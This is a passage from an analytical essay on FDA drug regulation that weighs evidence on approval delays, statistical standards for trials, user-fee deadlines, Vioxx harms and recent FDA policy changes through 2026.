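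So he compared 21,000 to 120,000 lives lost with 5,000 to 10,000 deaths and injuries avoided, and proposed letting companies sell unapproved drugs with a clear warning. The two estimates use different baselines. He based the losses on the FDA's entire review time, as if the alternative were no review, but based the gains on a comparison with countries that also reviewed drugs. This may not change the result much for the 1970s, when approval in four of five foreign countries took 6 to 18 months less than in the United States. Using that gap as the delay would still give a loss of 16,000 to 114,000 lives.

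A more serious omission is harm that nobody notices. A drug that slightly raises the risk of a heart attack could kill thousands of people without appearing on a list of disasters, because its victims would look like any other heart patients. Many victims of mistaken approvals are therefore invisible, as critics of the FDA say the victims of mistaken refusals are. Gieringer's list also leaves out dangerous drugs that companies never submitted because they expected a refusal. He left out some of the harm from regulation too, since he did not count non-fatal illness or drugs that companies never developed. His estimate makes it plausible that delay led to more deaths than it prevented in those decades, but the ratio of deaths caused to deaths prevented is little better than a guess.

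### Time spent on trials and time spent on review

In the 1970s, as now, companies spent much longer on trials than the FDA spent on its review. According to Wardell, a successful drug in 1976 took nearly nine years from the first application for human trials to approval. Trials took six of those years and the review two and a half. Some of the trials would have been necessary even without the FDA, since doctors need to know whether a drug works before they can use it well.

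The FDA could also stop research before there was anything to review, causing delays that would not appear in a comparison of approval dates. In 1969, by Wardell's account, the drug company Squibb wanted to test whether aspirin prevented further heart attacks in people who had already had one. One FDA official repeatedly asked for more data and animal studies, and the agency threatened to close all of Squibb's clinical research if the company went ahead. Squibb gave up, and five years later the National Institutes of Health began a $16 million trial of the same question.

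Other delays begin with the company's own decisions. A firm may launch a drug in Europe first because it is based there, or never apply in the United States because it expects few sales. But strict rules can influence these decisions. Up to 1969, American firms ran the first human tests of about 10% of their new compounds abroad, and by the late 1970s the share may have reached 45%. A late launch alone therefore does not show whether the regulator or the company was responsible.

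### Whether the lag has reversed

The gap began to narrow soon after Wardell's first study. By 1974 the British lead in antibacterial drugs had disappeared, and the FDA had approved several of the asthma and heart drugs whose absence had most concerned Wardell. By then Britain had also made its review more formal, and the FDA had removed some of its bottlenecks.

The lag persisted, according to a later comparison. *The drug lag* found that from 1977 to 1987 Britain was first with 114 new drugs and the United States with 41. Britain's average lead on the drugs it had first was about five years, while the United States' lead on its own firsts was under two and a half. The overall lag was no shorter in 1983–87 than in the five years before. It was longest for lung drugs, at 5.1 years, and under a year for drugs against infection.

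The change came after 1992, when Congress let the FDA collect fees from companies to pay for faster reviews. Before then, only 28% of new drugs approved in the United States had been approved there first. That share rose to 40% in 1992–97 and 50% after 1997, according to research summarised by Viscusi and Zeckhauser. A 2012 study by Downing and colleagues concluded that the United States no longer clearly lagged behind other countries. Some drugs still arrived late, such as the bowel cancer drug oxaliplatin, which the FDA approved in 2002 after at least 29 other countries had done so.

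These figures show that the old lag had largely gone by about 2010. The United States may even have moved ahead of each of the other countries, since the drugs first approved elsewhere were divided among many of them. But the figures are more than a decade old and do not compare the United States with Europe and Japan separately, so they are not enough to determine who gets new drugs first today.

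Patients may benefit when a drug is sold in other countries first. Among 381 drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004, patients reported fewer adverse reactions to those that had long been sold abroad. One likely reason is that doctors there had already found some of the dangers.

### COVID-19 vaccines and what people do while they wait

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually clear case for economists to study because everyone knew which disease the missing vaccine would prevent. Moderna finalised the genetic sequence of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, had a first batch ready for trials by 7 February, and injected its first volunteer on 16 March. That month, a senior government scientist told the Senate that a vaccine would take at least a year to a year and a half. The government then set up a $20 billion programme that paid companies to develop vaccines and ordered doses in advance.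 The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021, published in a journal in 2022) estimates the cost of another six months of delay. The simpler of its two methods multiplies 250,000 deaths by a vaccine effectiveness of 90% and a value of $2.1 million per life, which gives $0.47 trillion. The value per life is about a fifth of the usual American figure because most of those who died were old or already ill. They lost about four years of healthy life on average, compared with 19 for the population as a whole.

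That method leaves out most of what people gave up to avoid infection. Mulligan had earlier estimated that shutting down all non-essential activity for six months would cost $4.3 trillion and cut private production by 25.4%. If a vaccine's arrival raised production by 5%, it would avoid a proportionate share of that cost, or $0.85 trillion. Preventing half the deaths would add $0.26 trillion, for a total of $1.11 trillion. Other plausible assumptions give totals from $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion.

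The result depends mainly on how much a vaccine would revive the economy, which Mulligan assumed rather than measured. He also assumed that a six-month delay in authorisation would push back manufacturing and distribution by about six months. Yet companies were making doses before the FDA authorised them, and had distributed at least 14 million by the end of December. They could have stockpiled doses during a delay and made up some of the lost time. Even so, a cost of several hundred billion dollars is easy to believe, since deaths alone account for $0.47 trillion.

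Mulligan's more original point is that while people wait for a medicine, they protect themselves in other ways that nobody has to prove safe or effective to the FDA. One in five American adults skipped or postponed care for a serious health problem to avoid infection. Schools closed, and some districts would not reopen until teachers had been vaccinated. In one study he cites, maths results fell by about 14 percentage points, and full in-person teaching would have reduced that fall by 10 points compared with remote or part-time teaching.

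The FDA's caution could have prolonged the school closures but did not start them. Most states closed their schools on the day Moderna injected its first volunteer, when no regulator could have had a vaccine to approve. Mulligan's further claim that closing schools hardly slowed infection relies largely on his own earlier work.

Peltzman asked how many useless medicines the FDA's review kept off the market. Mulligan adds that the review can also push people towards something worse. His example is OxyContin, a strong painkiller that many people crushed to get high. A version that was harder to crush replaced it in 2010, and several studies found that many users moved to heroin and later to illegal fentanyl. The general argument is still sound, and it applies to ordinary drugs. In Wardell's milder case, Americans who could not get the safer sleeping pills often took barbiturates instead, which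 are far deadlier in an overdose.

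## How strong the evidence for a drug should have to be

Most of the deaths Gieringer blamed on the wait for timolol occurred while doctors had some evidence for beta-blockers but not the proof the FDA wanted. Whether that wait was a mistake depends on how much proof the agency should require and whether it should require the same amount for every disease.

### What the 2.5% level means

Even if a drug does nothing, patients who take it will often do slightly better than the comparison group by luck. Statisticians therefore calculate how likely a useless drug would be to produce a result at least as good as the trial's. By convention, the result counts as evidence of benefit if that chance is below 2.5%. This threshold, called the one-sided significance level, is equivalent to the more familiar two-sided 5%, which also counts the 2.5% of useless drugs that would look harmful by luck.

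At this level, one useless drug in 40 will pass a trial. If the FDA requires two separate trials, one in 1,600 will pass both.

The chance that an approved drug is useless depends on both the significance level and how many useless drugs companies test. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) considers an industry that tests twenty useless drugs for every effective one. If 5% of the useless drugs are approved, at least half of all approved drugs will be useless. If 2.5% are approved, at least a third will be.

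Passing the test also does not show that a drug helps much, since a large enough trial can detect a benefit too small to matter. The 2.5% level is the same whatever the side effects and however serious the disease. In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023), several of whom work at the FDA, call the choice of 2.5% "purely arbitrary" and mostly historical. They add that regulators weigh other things, so passing the test does not guarantee approval.

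### A different level for each disease

A looser standard of evidence leads to more mistaken approvals and fewer mistaken refusals, so the best standard depends on how much harm each mistake does. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, estimated both harms for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States and calculated which standard would do the least harm overall. An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method.

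They measure the harm of a mistaken refusal by the severity of the disease:

severity = (D + Y) / (D + N)

Here D is the number of people the disease kills in a year and N is the number living with it. Y is the total disability of the people living with it, with each condition weighted from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.005 and the last phase of an untreated cancer has a weight of 0.519. On this scale pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.

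They estimate the harm of a mistaken approval by applying the same formula to people injured by medical treatment, which gives 0.07 per patient whatever the disease. Refusing a good drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a bad one. For prostate cancer, approving a bad drug is somewhat worse than refusing a good one.

In the model, a trial has two groups of equal size, one on the new drug and the other on a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it improves the outcome by one-eighth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between patients. If it doesn't, it has side effects and no benefit. Expected harm includes harm during the trial, both to participants who take a useless drug and to everyone who has to wait for an effective one. The best trial size and significance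 level are those that together minimise expected harm.

The published paper puts the best level at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The table gives the 2015 figures for seven diseases. Its last column shows the results of the same formulas under the assumption that only 30% of the drugs work.

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best level if 50% of drugs work | Best level if 30% work |
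|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 11% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% | 6% |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 1,724 | 6.4% | 3% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 0.5% |

In the 2015 version, the 2.5% level is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five: diabetes, breast cancer, prostate cancer, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive lung disease. For ten of the 20, the best level is no more than about 5%. Tabarrok welcomed the paper in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) as support for the argument that the FDA is far too conservative. His reading is fair for pancreatic cancer, but much less so for heart disease.

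### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

The most important assumption is the 50% chance that a drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo chose it as a neutral starting point, and it fits the ethical principle that doctors should not randomise patients if they already know which treatment is better. But they concede that the FDA often has more information and should use it. If the chance were 60%, the best level for pancreatic cancer would rise to 51.2%, so more than half of useless drugs would pass.

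The evidence suggests that a drug entering phase 3 has a less than 50% chance of working. According to the FDA, only 25–30% of drugs that enter phase 3 move on. If trials detect about nine in ten effective drugs, roughly 30% of the drugs tested work. Using that figure lowers the best significance level for pancreatic cancer to 11%, as the table shows, and makes the usual 2.5% too lax for more than half of the 25 diseases. But even if only one drug in ten worked, the best level for pancreatic cancer would be about 4%, still above the usual 2.5%.

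The model also overstates the harm to patients of rejecting an effective drug. It counts the entire burden of the disease as harm, as if the drug would have cured it, although the trial is designed to detect a small improvement. If an effective drug removed a third of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best significance level would be about 9%, or between 4% and 5% if only 30% of drugs worked.

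Other assumptions make the model too strict. Many useless drugs do less harm than it assumes. It also treats the supply of new drugs as fixed, but the large trials it recommends would be expensive and might discourage companies from developing some drugs. The pancreatic cancer trial alone would need about one in eleven Americans living with the disease.

Chaudhuri and colleagues used a survey that asked people with heart failure to choose between hypothetical devices with different risks and benefits, rather than using disease burden as a stand-in for what patients want. For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the significance level that best matched the answers was 3.2%. For the more risk-averse patients, it could be below 2.5%.

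The case for a looser standard for the deadliest diseases therefore holds under reasonable changes to the model, although the 28% figure does not. The claim that the FDA is too strict in general has much weaker support here, because whether it is too strict for common, less severe diseases depends on how many of the drugs in trials work.

### Coronary stents in Europe and the United States

Another way to judge a standard is to compare places with different ones. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compares the United States and the European Union on coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. The FDA required proof that a stent was safe and effective, which usually meant a large randomised trial. In the European Union, private certifying organisations checked safety and basic performance, and a smaller trial was usually enough.

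They used monthly prices and sales from 2004 to 2013 at 372 American hospitals and 416 European ones. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States 10 months later than in Europe on average, or 17 months later if they were coated with a drug. But the typical stent entering the American market had been tested in trials with 1,313 patients, compared with 280 in Europe, and most European stents had no published trial.

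Some stents were on sale in Europe while their makers were still testing them for the FDA. European hospitals used these stents more as the trials went on, and their use became steadier. Neither happened with stents that were not in American trials. Grennan and Town conclude that European doctors were learning from the American trials. They found almost no sign that doctors learned from using the stents, which counts against Peltzman's assumption that doctors soon find out whether a product works. But nobody systematically recorded how European patients fared with each stent, so doctors had little to learn from.

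Grennan and Town then built a model in which longer trials make doctors more certain of a stent's quality but delay it and cost its maker $1.6 million a month. The combined benefit to patients and companies was greatest when trials lasted 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required. Trials of that length would raise the total benefit by about 4–6% over the European rule if Europe could not learn from American trials. American delays were close enough to that length that the researchers could not distinguish American policy from the best policy in their model.

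American policy may still not have been exactly right, because in one version of the model the margin of error for the optimum runs from about 8 to 24 months. The optimum also depends on the product. It would fall to 7 months if trials cost twice as much and some companies dropped out as a result. If new stents varied half as much in quality, the best policy would add at most one month of trials and bring almost no benefit.

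Grennan and Town liken the European requirements for stents to phases 1 and 2 of drug trials, and the extra American requirements to phase 3. Their result suggests that substantial phase 3 testing can be worth the delay. It doesn't show whether safety testing is worthwhile, because both regions required it. Stents are easier to judge than many drugs, since a small group of specialists follows the research closely and the benefits and risks can be measured fairly well on one scale. A drug may help with one problem and cause another, and family doctors may prescribe it without knowing the trials.

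The study also starts with stents that companies had already invented, so its model cannot measure the loss from stents that were never developed because of the rules. Peltzman's main concern was drugs lost in this way. The study is good evidence that trials can produce information worth waiting for, but it does not refute Peltzman's estimate.

### Keeping useless drugs out of trials

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, derives a significance level from the way strict standards discourage companies from gambling on useless drugs. Suppose a company knows its drug is useless. A trial costs c, approval would bring in a profit of b, and the drug has a chance α of passing by luck. The company expects to lose money on the trial if

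α × b < c, or α < c / b.

Any level below c / b therefore keeps useless drugs out of trials. Lowering the level further rejects more good drugs without keeping out any more useless ones.

Tetenov's lecture *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017) applies the formula to phase 3 trials, which cost an average of $119.2 million. It uses $802 million as the profit from approval. This is the average research spending per approved drug, which an earlier study had found to be roughly equal to profits. Dividing the trial cost by this profit gives a significance level of 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times the average, which lowers their level to 2.7%.

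By this reasoning, the usual 2.5% threshold is about right for best-selling drugs and stricter than necessary for average ones. Companies rarely know that a drug is useless before phase 3, but Tetenov's result also holds for uncertain companies under some further assumptions. If a company's own information implies that its drug would do more harm than good on average, the trial will not be worth paying for.

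This is also a reason to doubt the very loose levels in the disease-burden model. If a useless drug for pancreatic cancer had a 28% chance of passing, a company would profit on average from testing it whenever approval was worth more than about 3.6 times the cost of the trial. On Tetenov's average figures, approval is worth 6.7 times the cost. Companies would therefore have reason to test more drugs that they doubt will work, and the assumption that a drug has a 50% chance of working, on which the 28% depends, would no longer hold.

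Strict testing can also help sellers by giving buyers confidence. In Grennan and Town's model, 24% of patients examined for narrowed arteries receive a stent under the European rules. Without testing, 12.5% would, because doctors would choose other treatments over a stent of unknown quality. The 12.5% estimate is an extrapolation, since Europe and the United States both required some testing.

### Prescribing without proof

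American doctors already prescribe many drugs without the proof of efficacy that the FDA requires from companies. Using an approved drug for an unapproved purpose, as some did with propranolol, is called off-label prescribing. Tabarrok's blog, Marginal Revolution, refers to a "long-standing doctrine that the FDA does not control the practice of medicine".

In *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* (2000), Tabarrok used off-label prescribing to argue against the 1962 efficacy requirement. Most doctors regard prescribing off-label as a normal part of medicine, and they rely on journals, colleagues and experience when they do it. Tabarrok argued that the practice would be a disaster if patients needed the FDA to check that a drug works. He concluded that the agency could check safety and leave efficacy to doctors.

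Off-label prescribing shows that medicine can function without FDA approval of every use, but the evidence for those uses is often poor. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006), studied 160 common drugs and estimated that 21% of their use in 2001 was off-label. About 73% of that off-label use had little or no scientific support.

These drugs may have helped patients despite the lack of evidence, but Eguale and colleagues, in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (2016), found signs of harm among about 46,000 patients in Quebec. Side effects were roughly 50% more common when doctors prescribed a drug off-label without strong evidence than when they prescribed it for an approved use. Off-label uses with strong evidence carried no clear extra risk. Patients who receive unproven treatments may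 differ from others in ways the study could not measure.

These studies weaken Tabarrok's argument, because they suggest that doctors and companies often do not produce good evidence unless someone requires it. A company that can already sell its drug has less reason to pay for a trial that might fail. Drugs prescribed off-label have also passed safety tests and been shown to work for at least one condition, so they are a poor guide to a market in which companies did not have to prove that their drugs work.

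### One trial or two

In February 2026 the FDA made one main trial plus confirmatory evidence the default, but did not change the 2.5% level. Without the confirmatory evidence, requiring one trial instead of two would raise a useless drug's chance of passing from one in 1,600 to one in 40. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 drugs if each trial detected 90% of the effective ones.

| Share of drugs that work | Effective drugs that pass one trial | Useless drugs that pass one trial | Effective drugs that pass two trials | Useless drugs that pass two trials |
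|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | About 13 | 405 | Fewer than 1 |
| 30% | 270 | About 18 | 243 | Fewer than 1 |
| 10% | 90 | About 23 | 81 | Fewer than 1 |

If 30% of the drugs work, dropping the second trial lets through an additional 27 effective drugs and about 17 useless ones. That is a gain unless a mistaken approval is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. If only 10% work, dropping the trial lets through an additional 9 effective drugs and 22 useless ones, which is much harder to justify.

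These figures leave out the time and money that companies save by running one trial, and any useless drugs that the confirmatory evidence catches. They also leave out that a second trial can expose problems other than bad luck, such as a flawed way of measuring symptoms. The effect of the change will depend on what the FDA accepts as confirmatory evidence.

Richard Pazdur, a cancer specialist who had worked at the FDA since 1999, opposed the plan shortly after becoming its top drug regulator in November 2025. The Washington Post journalists Diamond and Roubein described the dispute in *Top FDA drug regulator raises alarms about expediting approvals*, citing anonymous sources. Makary, then the commissioner, argued that relying on a single study for more decisions, such as changes to drug labels, would let the agency respond faster to new evidence. Pazdur replied that many cases might need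 several studies, which would better protect the public. He also objected to Makary's plans to exclude career scientists from matters that touched on political priorities. Pazdur announced his retirement within weeks.

Pazdur's objection is strongest for drugs with weak evidence before phase 3, because fewer of them are likely to work. It is weaker where earlier trials or results from related drugs already suggest that the drug works.

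### Counting what is already known

In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on a formal way to use such earlier evidence. In a Bayesian trial, statisticians begin with a "prior", a statement of how large the drug's effect is likely to be given what they already know. They combine it with the trial's results to get a new estimate. According to Healthcare Economist's *How does FDA recommend using Bayesian Statistics to inform Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2026), companies must state the prior and the criteria for success in advance and use simulations to show how the design would perform.

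When a prior contains substantial information, the FDA no longer insists on a fixed limit on a useless drug's chance of passing. A company can propose another criterion, such as one based on risks and benefits. The statisticians Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek call this change "a major break from the past" in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*. In principle, it leaves room for standards that vary with the disease, as Isakov and colleagues recommend.

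The choice of prior can decide the result. Suppose a drug improves patients' scores on a symptom scale by 1.5 points, with a standard error of 1. A useless drug would do at least this well about 7% of the time, so the trial fails by the usual test. If earlier studies suggested an improvement of 2 points, also with a standard error of 1, combining the two gives a 99% probability that the drug helps. A sceptical prior centred on no effect, with the same standard error, gives 86%.

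Sander Greenland, a statistician at the University of California, Los Angeles, fears that this will let researchers skew their data towards the outcome they want, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). Priors meant to express ignorance can also mislead. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) shows that one standard prior of this kind makes enormous benefits and enormous harms the most likely results. But drugs that reach phase 3 typically reduce the risk of a bad outcome by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

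Gelman and colleagues support the guidance but share the worry about favourable priors. They want companies to state the prior clearly and show how much it affects the result. They also point out that the FDA already uses earlier knowledge informally. They cite a survey of 912 applications that found the agency did not consistently refer to its previous reasoning. Some drugs won approval on a later attempt because officials had reinterpreted the same evidence, much as they did with RP1. A written prior would at least let outsiders see what had changed.

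## Fees and deadlines for faster decisions

The 180-day limit in the 1962 law did little to hurry the FDA, because officials faced no penalty for missing it. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) to give companies the faster decisions they wanted and the agency the extra staff it wanted. Congress has renewed the act about every five years since.

### The bargain of 1992

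Under the Act, companies pay fees that fund the FDA's drug reviews, and the FDA accepts target dates for its decisions. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) reports that in 1993 a company paid $100,000 to submit an application with clinical data, plus yearly charges for its factories and products. By 2004 the application fee was $573,500. By 2008 fees supplied about half of the $680 million the FDA was spending on new-drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

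In return, the FDA must finish 90% of its reviews on time. Drugs that promise a significant improvement over existing treatments get a priority review, which has a six-month deadline. For other drugs the deadline was 12 months at first and 10 months from 1997.

Officials can meet a deadline without approving the drug, because a complete response letter, which declines to approve the application in its current form, also counts. The company pays when it applies, so the FDA keeps the fee even if it refuses the drug. But the agency depends on Congress to renew the fees, and it would have a weak case for renewal if it had missed its targets.

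*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains that the threat of losing the money gives the deadlines their force. A missed deadline is easy to see and could lose the FDA tens of millions of dollars that it needs for staff, while the damage from a hurried decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. Delay is therefore no longer the hidden mistake the Friedmans described. The deadlines also apply to every new drug, so they put some pressure on officials even when a disease has no rich patients' association to complain about the wait.

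Reviews got much faster after the law passed. Philipson and colleagues studied 662 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1979 and 2002. Before the law, review times were falling by 2% a year. They fell 6–7 percentage points a year faster than that in the first five years after it, and 3–4 points faster in the next five. These rates imply that review times fell by about half over the ten years, compared with less than a fifth under the old trend.

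Some of this speed came from hiring. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and Carpenter's earlier work had linked extra staff to shorter reviews. But extra staff cannot explain why approvals clustered at the deadlines. According to Carpenter and colleagues, once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. For other drugs, approvals bunched in the twelfth month until 1997, and in the tenth month once the deadline moved to ten months.

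The drop after the deadline may be an unintended effect of the 90% target. A late drug can no longer count towards the target, so officials have less reason to hurry it than one whose deadline is still ahead.

### Converting speed into life-years

Faster reviews bring good drugs to patients sooner, but they may let more bad ones through. Philipson and colleagues tried to weigh these effects. For each drug, they used the trend before 1992 to predict when the FDA would have approved it without the law. They used the sales of 284 drugs to put a value on the months gained.

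The researchers estimated companies' gains in profit by subtracting production costs and fees from sales. The gain to patients was harder to measure, so they made two alternative assumptions. If companies charged everyone the same price, patients would gain about half as much as companies while a drug was under patent. If companies could charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, patients would gain only after the patent expired and cheap copies arrived. The total gain was $31 billion on the first assumption and $18 billion on the second. A revised version of the paper, published in 2008, gave a range of $14–31 billion.

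The researchers converted the money into life-years by dividing it by the value of a life-year. Their headline figure of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years assumes a value of $100,000 each. Nobody counted how many extra years patients lived, and about $13 billion of the $18 billion in the lower estimate is company profit. The researchers also considered values of up to $300,000 per life-year, which would reduce the figure to between 60,000 and 103,000 life-years.

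To estimate the harm, they looked at the new drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. They assumed that the law was to blame for all of these drugs and that none had helped any patient. Under these harsh assumptions, the drugs caused a loss of about 56,000 life-years, which is still less than the gain. They also found that companies withdrew 2–3% of new drugs both before and after 1992.

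Valuing drugs by their sales has the weakness that critics found in Peltzman's work. Philipson also advised the FDA's commissioner during part of the research period. But the most serious problem was in the estimate of harm.

### What Vioxx does to the sum

The figure of 56,000 life-years relied on reports of side effects that doctors, patients and companies sent to the FDA. The agency warns against using these reports to calculate how often a drug causes harm. For some types of drug, 94% of harmful events go unreported.

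Merck introduced the arthritis painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so doctors had little reason to suspect Vioxx and report it. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, and several colleagues instead used medical records from Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan, to compare members who took Vioxx with those who took similar painkillers. They then applied the extra risk to all Vioxx prescriptions in the country. The table shows how far their estimates are from the reports, counting 16.2 life-years for each death, as Philipson and colleagues did.

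| | From reports to the FDA | From medical records, low | From medical records, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious heart attacks | 8,013 | 88,000 | 140,000 |
| Deaths | 1,349 | 38,720 | 61,600 |
| Life-years lost | About 22,000 | About 627,000 | About 998,000 |

These deaths cost between $32 billion and $232 billion, depending on the value of a life-year and the discount rate for later years. Even the largest estimated gain from the fee law, $31 billion, leaves a net loss of $1 billion to $201 billion. The harm from a single drug could therefore have cancelled the benefits of faster access to all the others.

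Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, objected to Graham's figures. "These are not real deaths," she said, calling them the product of a mathematical model full of assumptions. Any estimate has to use such a model, because no one can tell which heart attacks Vioxx caused, but some of the assumptions are open to doubt. Members of one California health plan may not resemble other Americans. Doctors may have given Vioxx to patients who were already at higher risk. A loss of 16.2 years also seems high for people prone to heart attacks, and the calculation leaves out the benefit of pain relief.

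These doubts could lower the estimate considerably, but the original one would still be wrong. If people had reported 6% of the deaths, the 1,349 reports would imply about 22,000 deaths and 364,000 lost life-years, still more than the highest estimate of the life-years gained from the law.

A better defence of the fee law is that it did not cause all the deaths from Vioxx. Measured in life-years, the law did more harm than good only if it caused more than 18% of those deaths, using the smallest estimate of its gain and the largest death toll, or more than 49%, using the largest gain and the smallest death toll. Without deadlines, the FDA might have approved Vioxx a year later. If Merck had still withdrawn it on the same date, patients would have taken it for about four years instead of five, so the law would be responsible for roughly a fifth of the deaths. In that case, the law would still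 have done more good than harm under most combinations of the estimates.

If a slower review of Vioxx would have ended in refusal, the faster review did much more harm than good. Some accounts say that Merck knew of the heart risk before the FDA approved the drug. Extra months would have helped only if reviewers had discovered that evidence and judged it bad enough to refuse the drug or restrict its use, and nobody has shown that they would have.

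Vioxx also makes the steady withdrawal rate less reassuring. Two periods can each have 2–3% of their drugs withdrawn and still differ by tens of thousands of deaths, because a withdrawn drug may have had a few thousand users or millions.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

If deadlines make officials careless, the drugs they approve at the last moment should turn out worse than the rest. Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared 97 drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with 216 approved at other times. Of the drugs approved near the deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, compared with 3.2% of the others.

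FDA economists tried to reproduce this result from the agency's records and could not. In July, Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" too. KFF Health News reported his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs near the deadline (about 13) and 5% of 226 others (about 11). The difference is still large, but with so few drugs it depends heavily on how researchers classify a handful of them.

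The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues covered 337 drugs that the FDA approved from 1993 to 2007. It adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, the type of review, the year, and the number of existing drugs for the disease. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals were rare, so the second figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 1.5 to 32.

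The researchers suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, when officials write the label that tells doctors who should not take the drug. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Advisory committees also examined a smaller share of new drugs after the deadlines began.

A drug with worrying side effects takes longer to review, so its risks, instead of the deadline, may explain both why it reached the deadline and why it had problems later. Carpenter's team tried to rule this out by comparing the drugs with ones the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and they report similar results.

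Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, was not persuaded. In *Time Enough for Safety*, he, Schick and Lanthier say that the 2012 data contain clear errors and that the analysis leaves out obvious factors. After correcting for both, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". But so few drugs have serious safety problems that a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The bunching of approvals before deadlines is well established, and harm from it is plausible, but nobody has proved that harm or ruled it out.

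Neither side studied refusals, partly because the FDA does not consistently release data on the drugs it turns down. Carpenter's team remarks that refusing a drug before the deadline often just returns the work to the company, at much less risk to the agency's reputation. An official who still has doubts as the deadline arrives can therefore meet it safely by refusing the drug. Deadlines may cause hasty refusals as well as hasty approvals, but a study of approved drugs would miss the refusals.

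### The December rush

Removing the deadlines might not stop regulators from rushing. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked at the dates of more than 8,000 approvals in the United States, Europe and East Asia. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the 8.3% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year.

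These regulators have different official deadlines, none of which requires a burst of approvals at the end of the year. The FDA reports its output for a fiscal year that ends in September. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and in the week before major holidays, including Thanksgiving in the United States and the Lunar New Year in East Asia.

Cohen and colleagues think officials like to finish pending work before a break. The December surge was larger in years with few approvals up to November. They found no sign that companies timed their applications to take advantage of it, or that the drugs approved in December were more complicated.

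Drugs from these busy periods had more reported side effects, including more deaths. The researchers roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. The estimate relies on the same kind of voluntary reports that misled Philipson and colleagues about Vioxx, and widely used drugs get more reports than others.

The December surge in approvals is some evidence against the view that officials under pressure always protect themselves by refusing. Cohen and colleagues suggest that hurried regulators lean towards approval because people judge them by how many drugs they approve, while side effects may take years to emerge. However, they could not see the dates of refusals, so they could not rule out a December surge in those as well.

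They also accept that a hasty review could do good if regulators are normally too strict, but it would still make no sense to relax the standard only for drugs that happen to reach the end of the queue in December. They propose spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or giving some drugs from busy periods a second look before they go on sale.

### Vouchers for a review in one or two months

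In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which would get a few drugs a decision one to two months after the company completed its application, instead of the usual 10 to 12 months. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, created the programme without a new law. Drugs could qualify by serving "national priorities", such as meeting a large unmet medical need.

The 1992 law provided money for more reviewers along with its deadlines, but the vouchers brought a deadline without new money, at an agency that had just lost many staff to layoffs and resignations. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, told the Associated Press that the FDA could not do its normal detailed review in one or two months and did not have the resources to try. Staff working on an obesity pill said their superiors had told them they could skip certain steps. The Independent's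 *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program* reports these accounts and adds that FDA reviews were already the fastest in the world.

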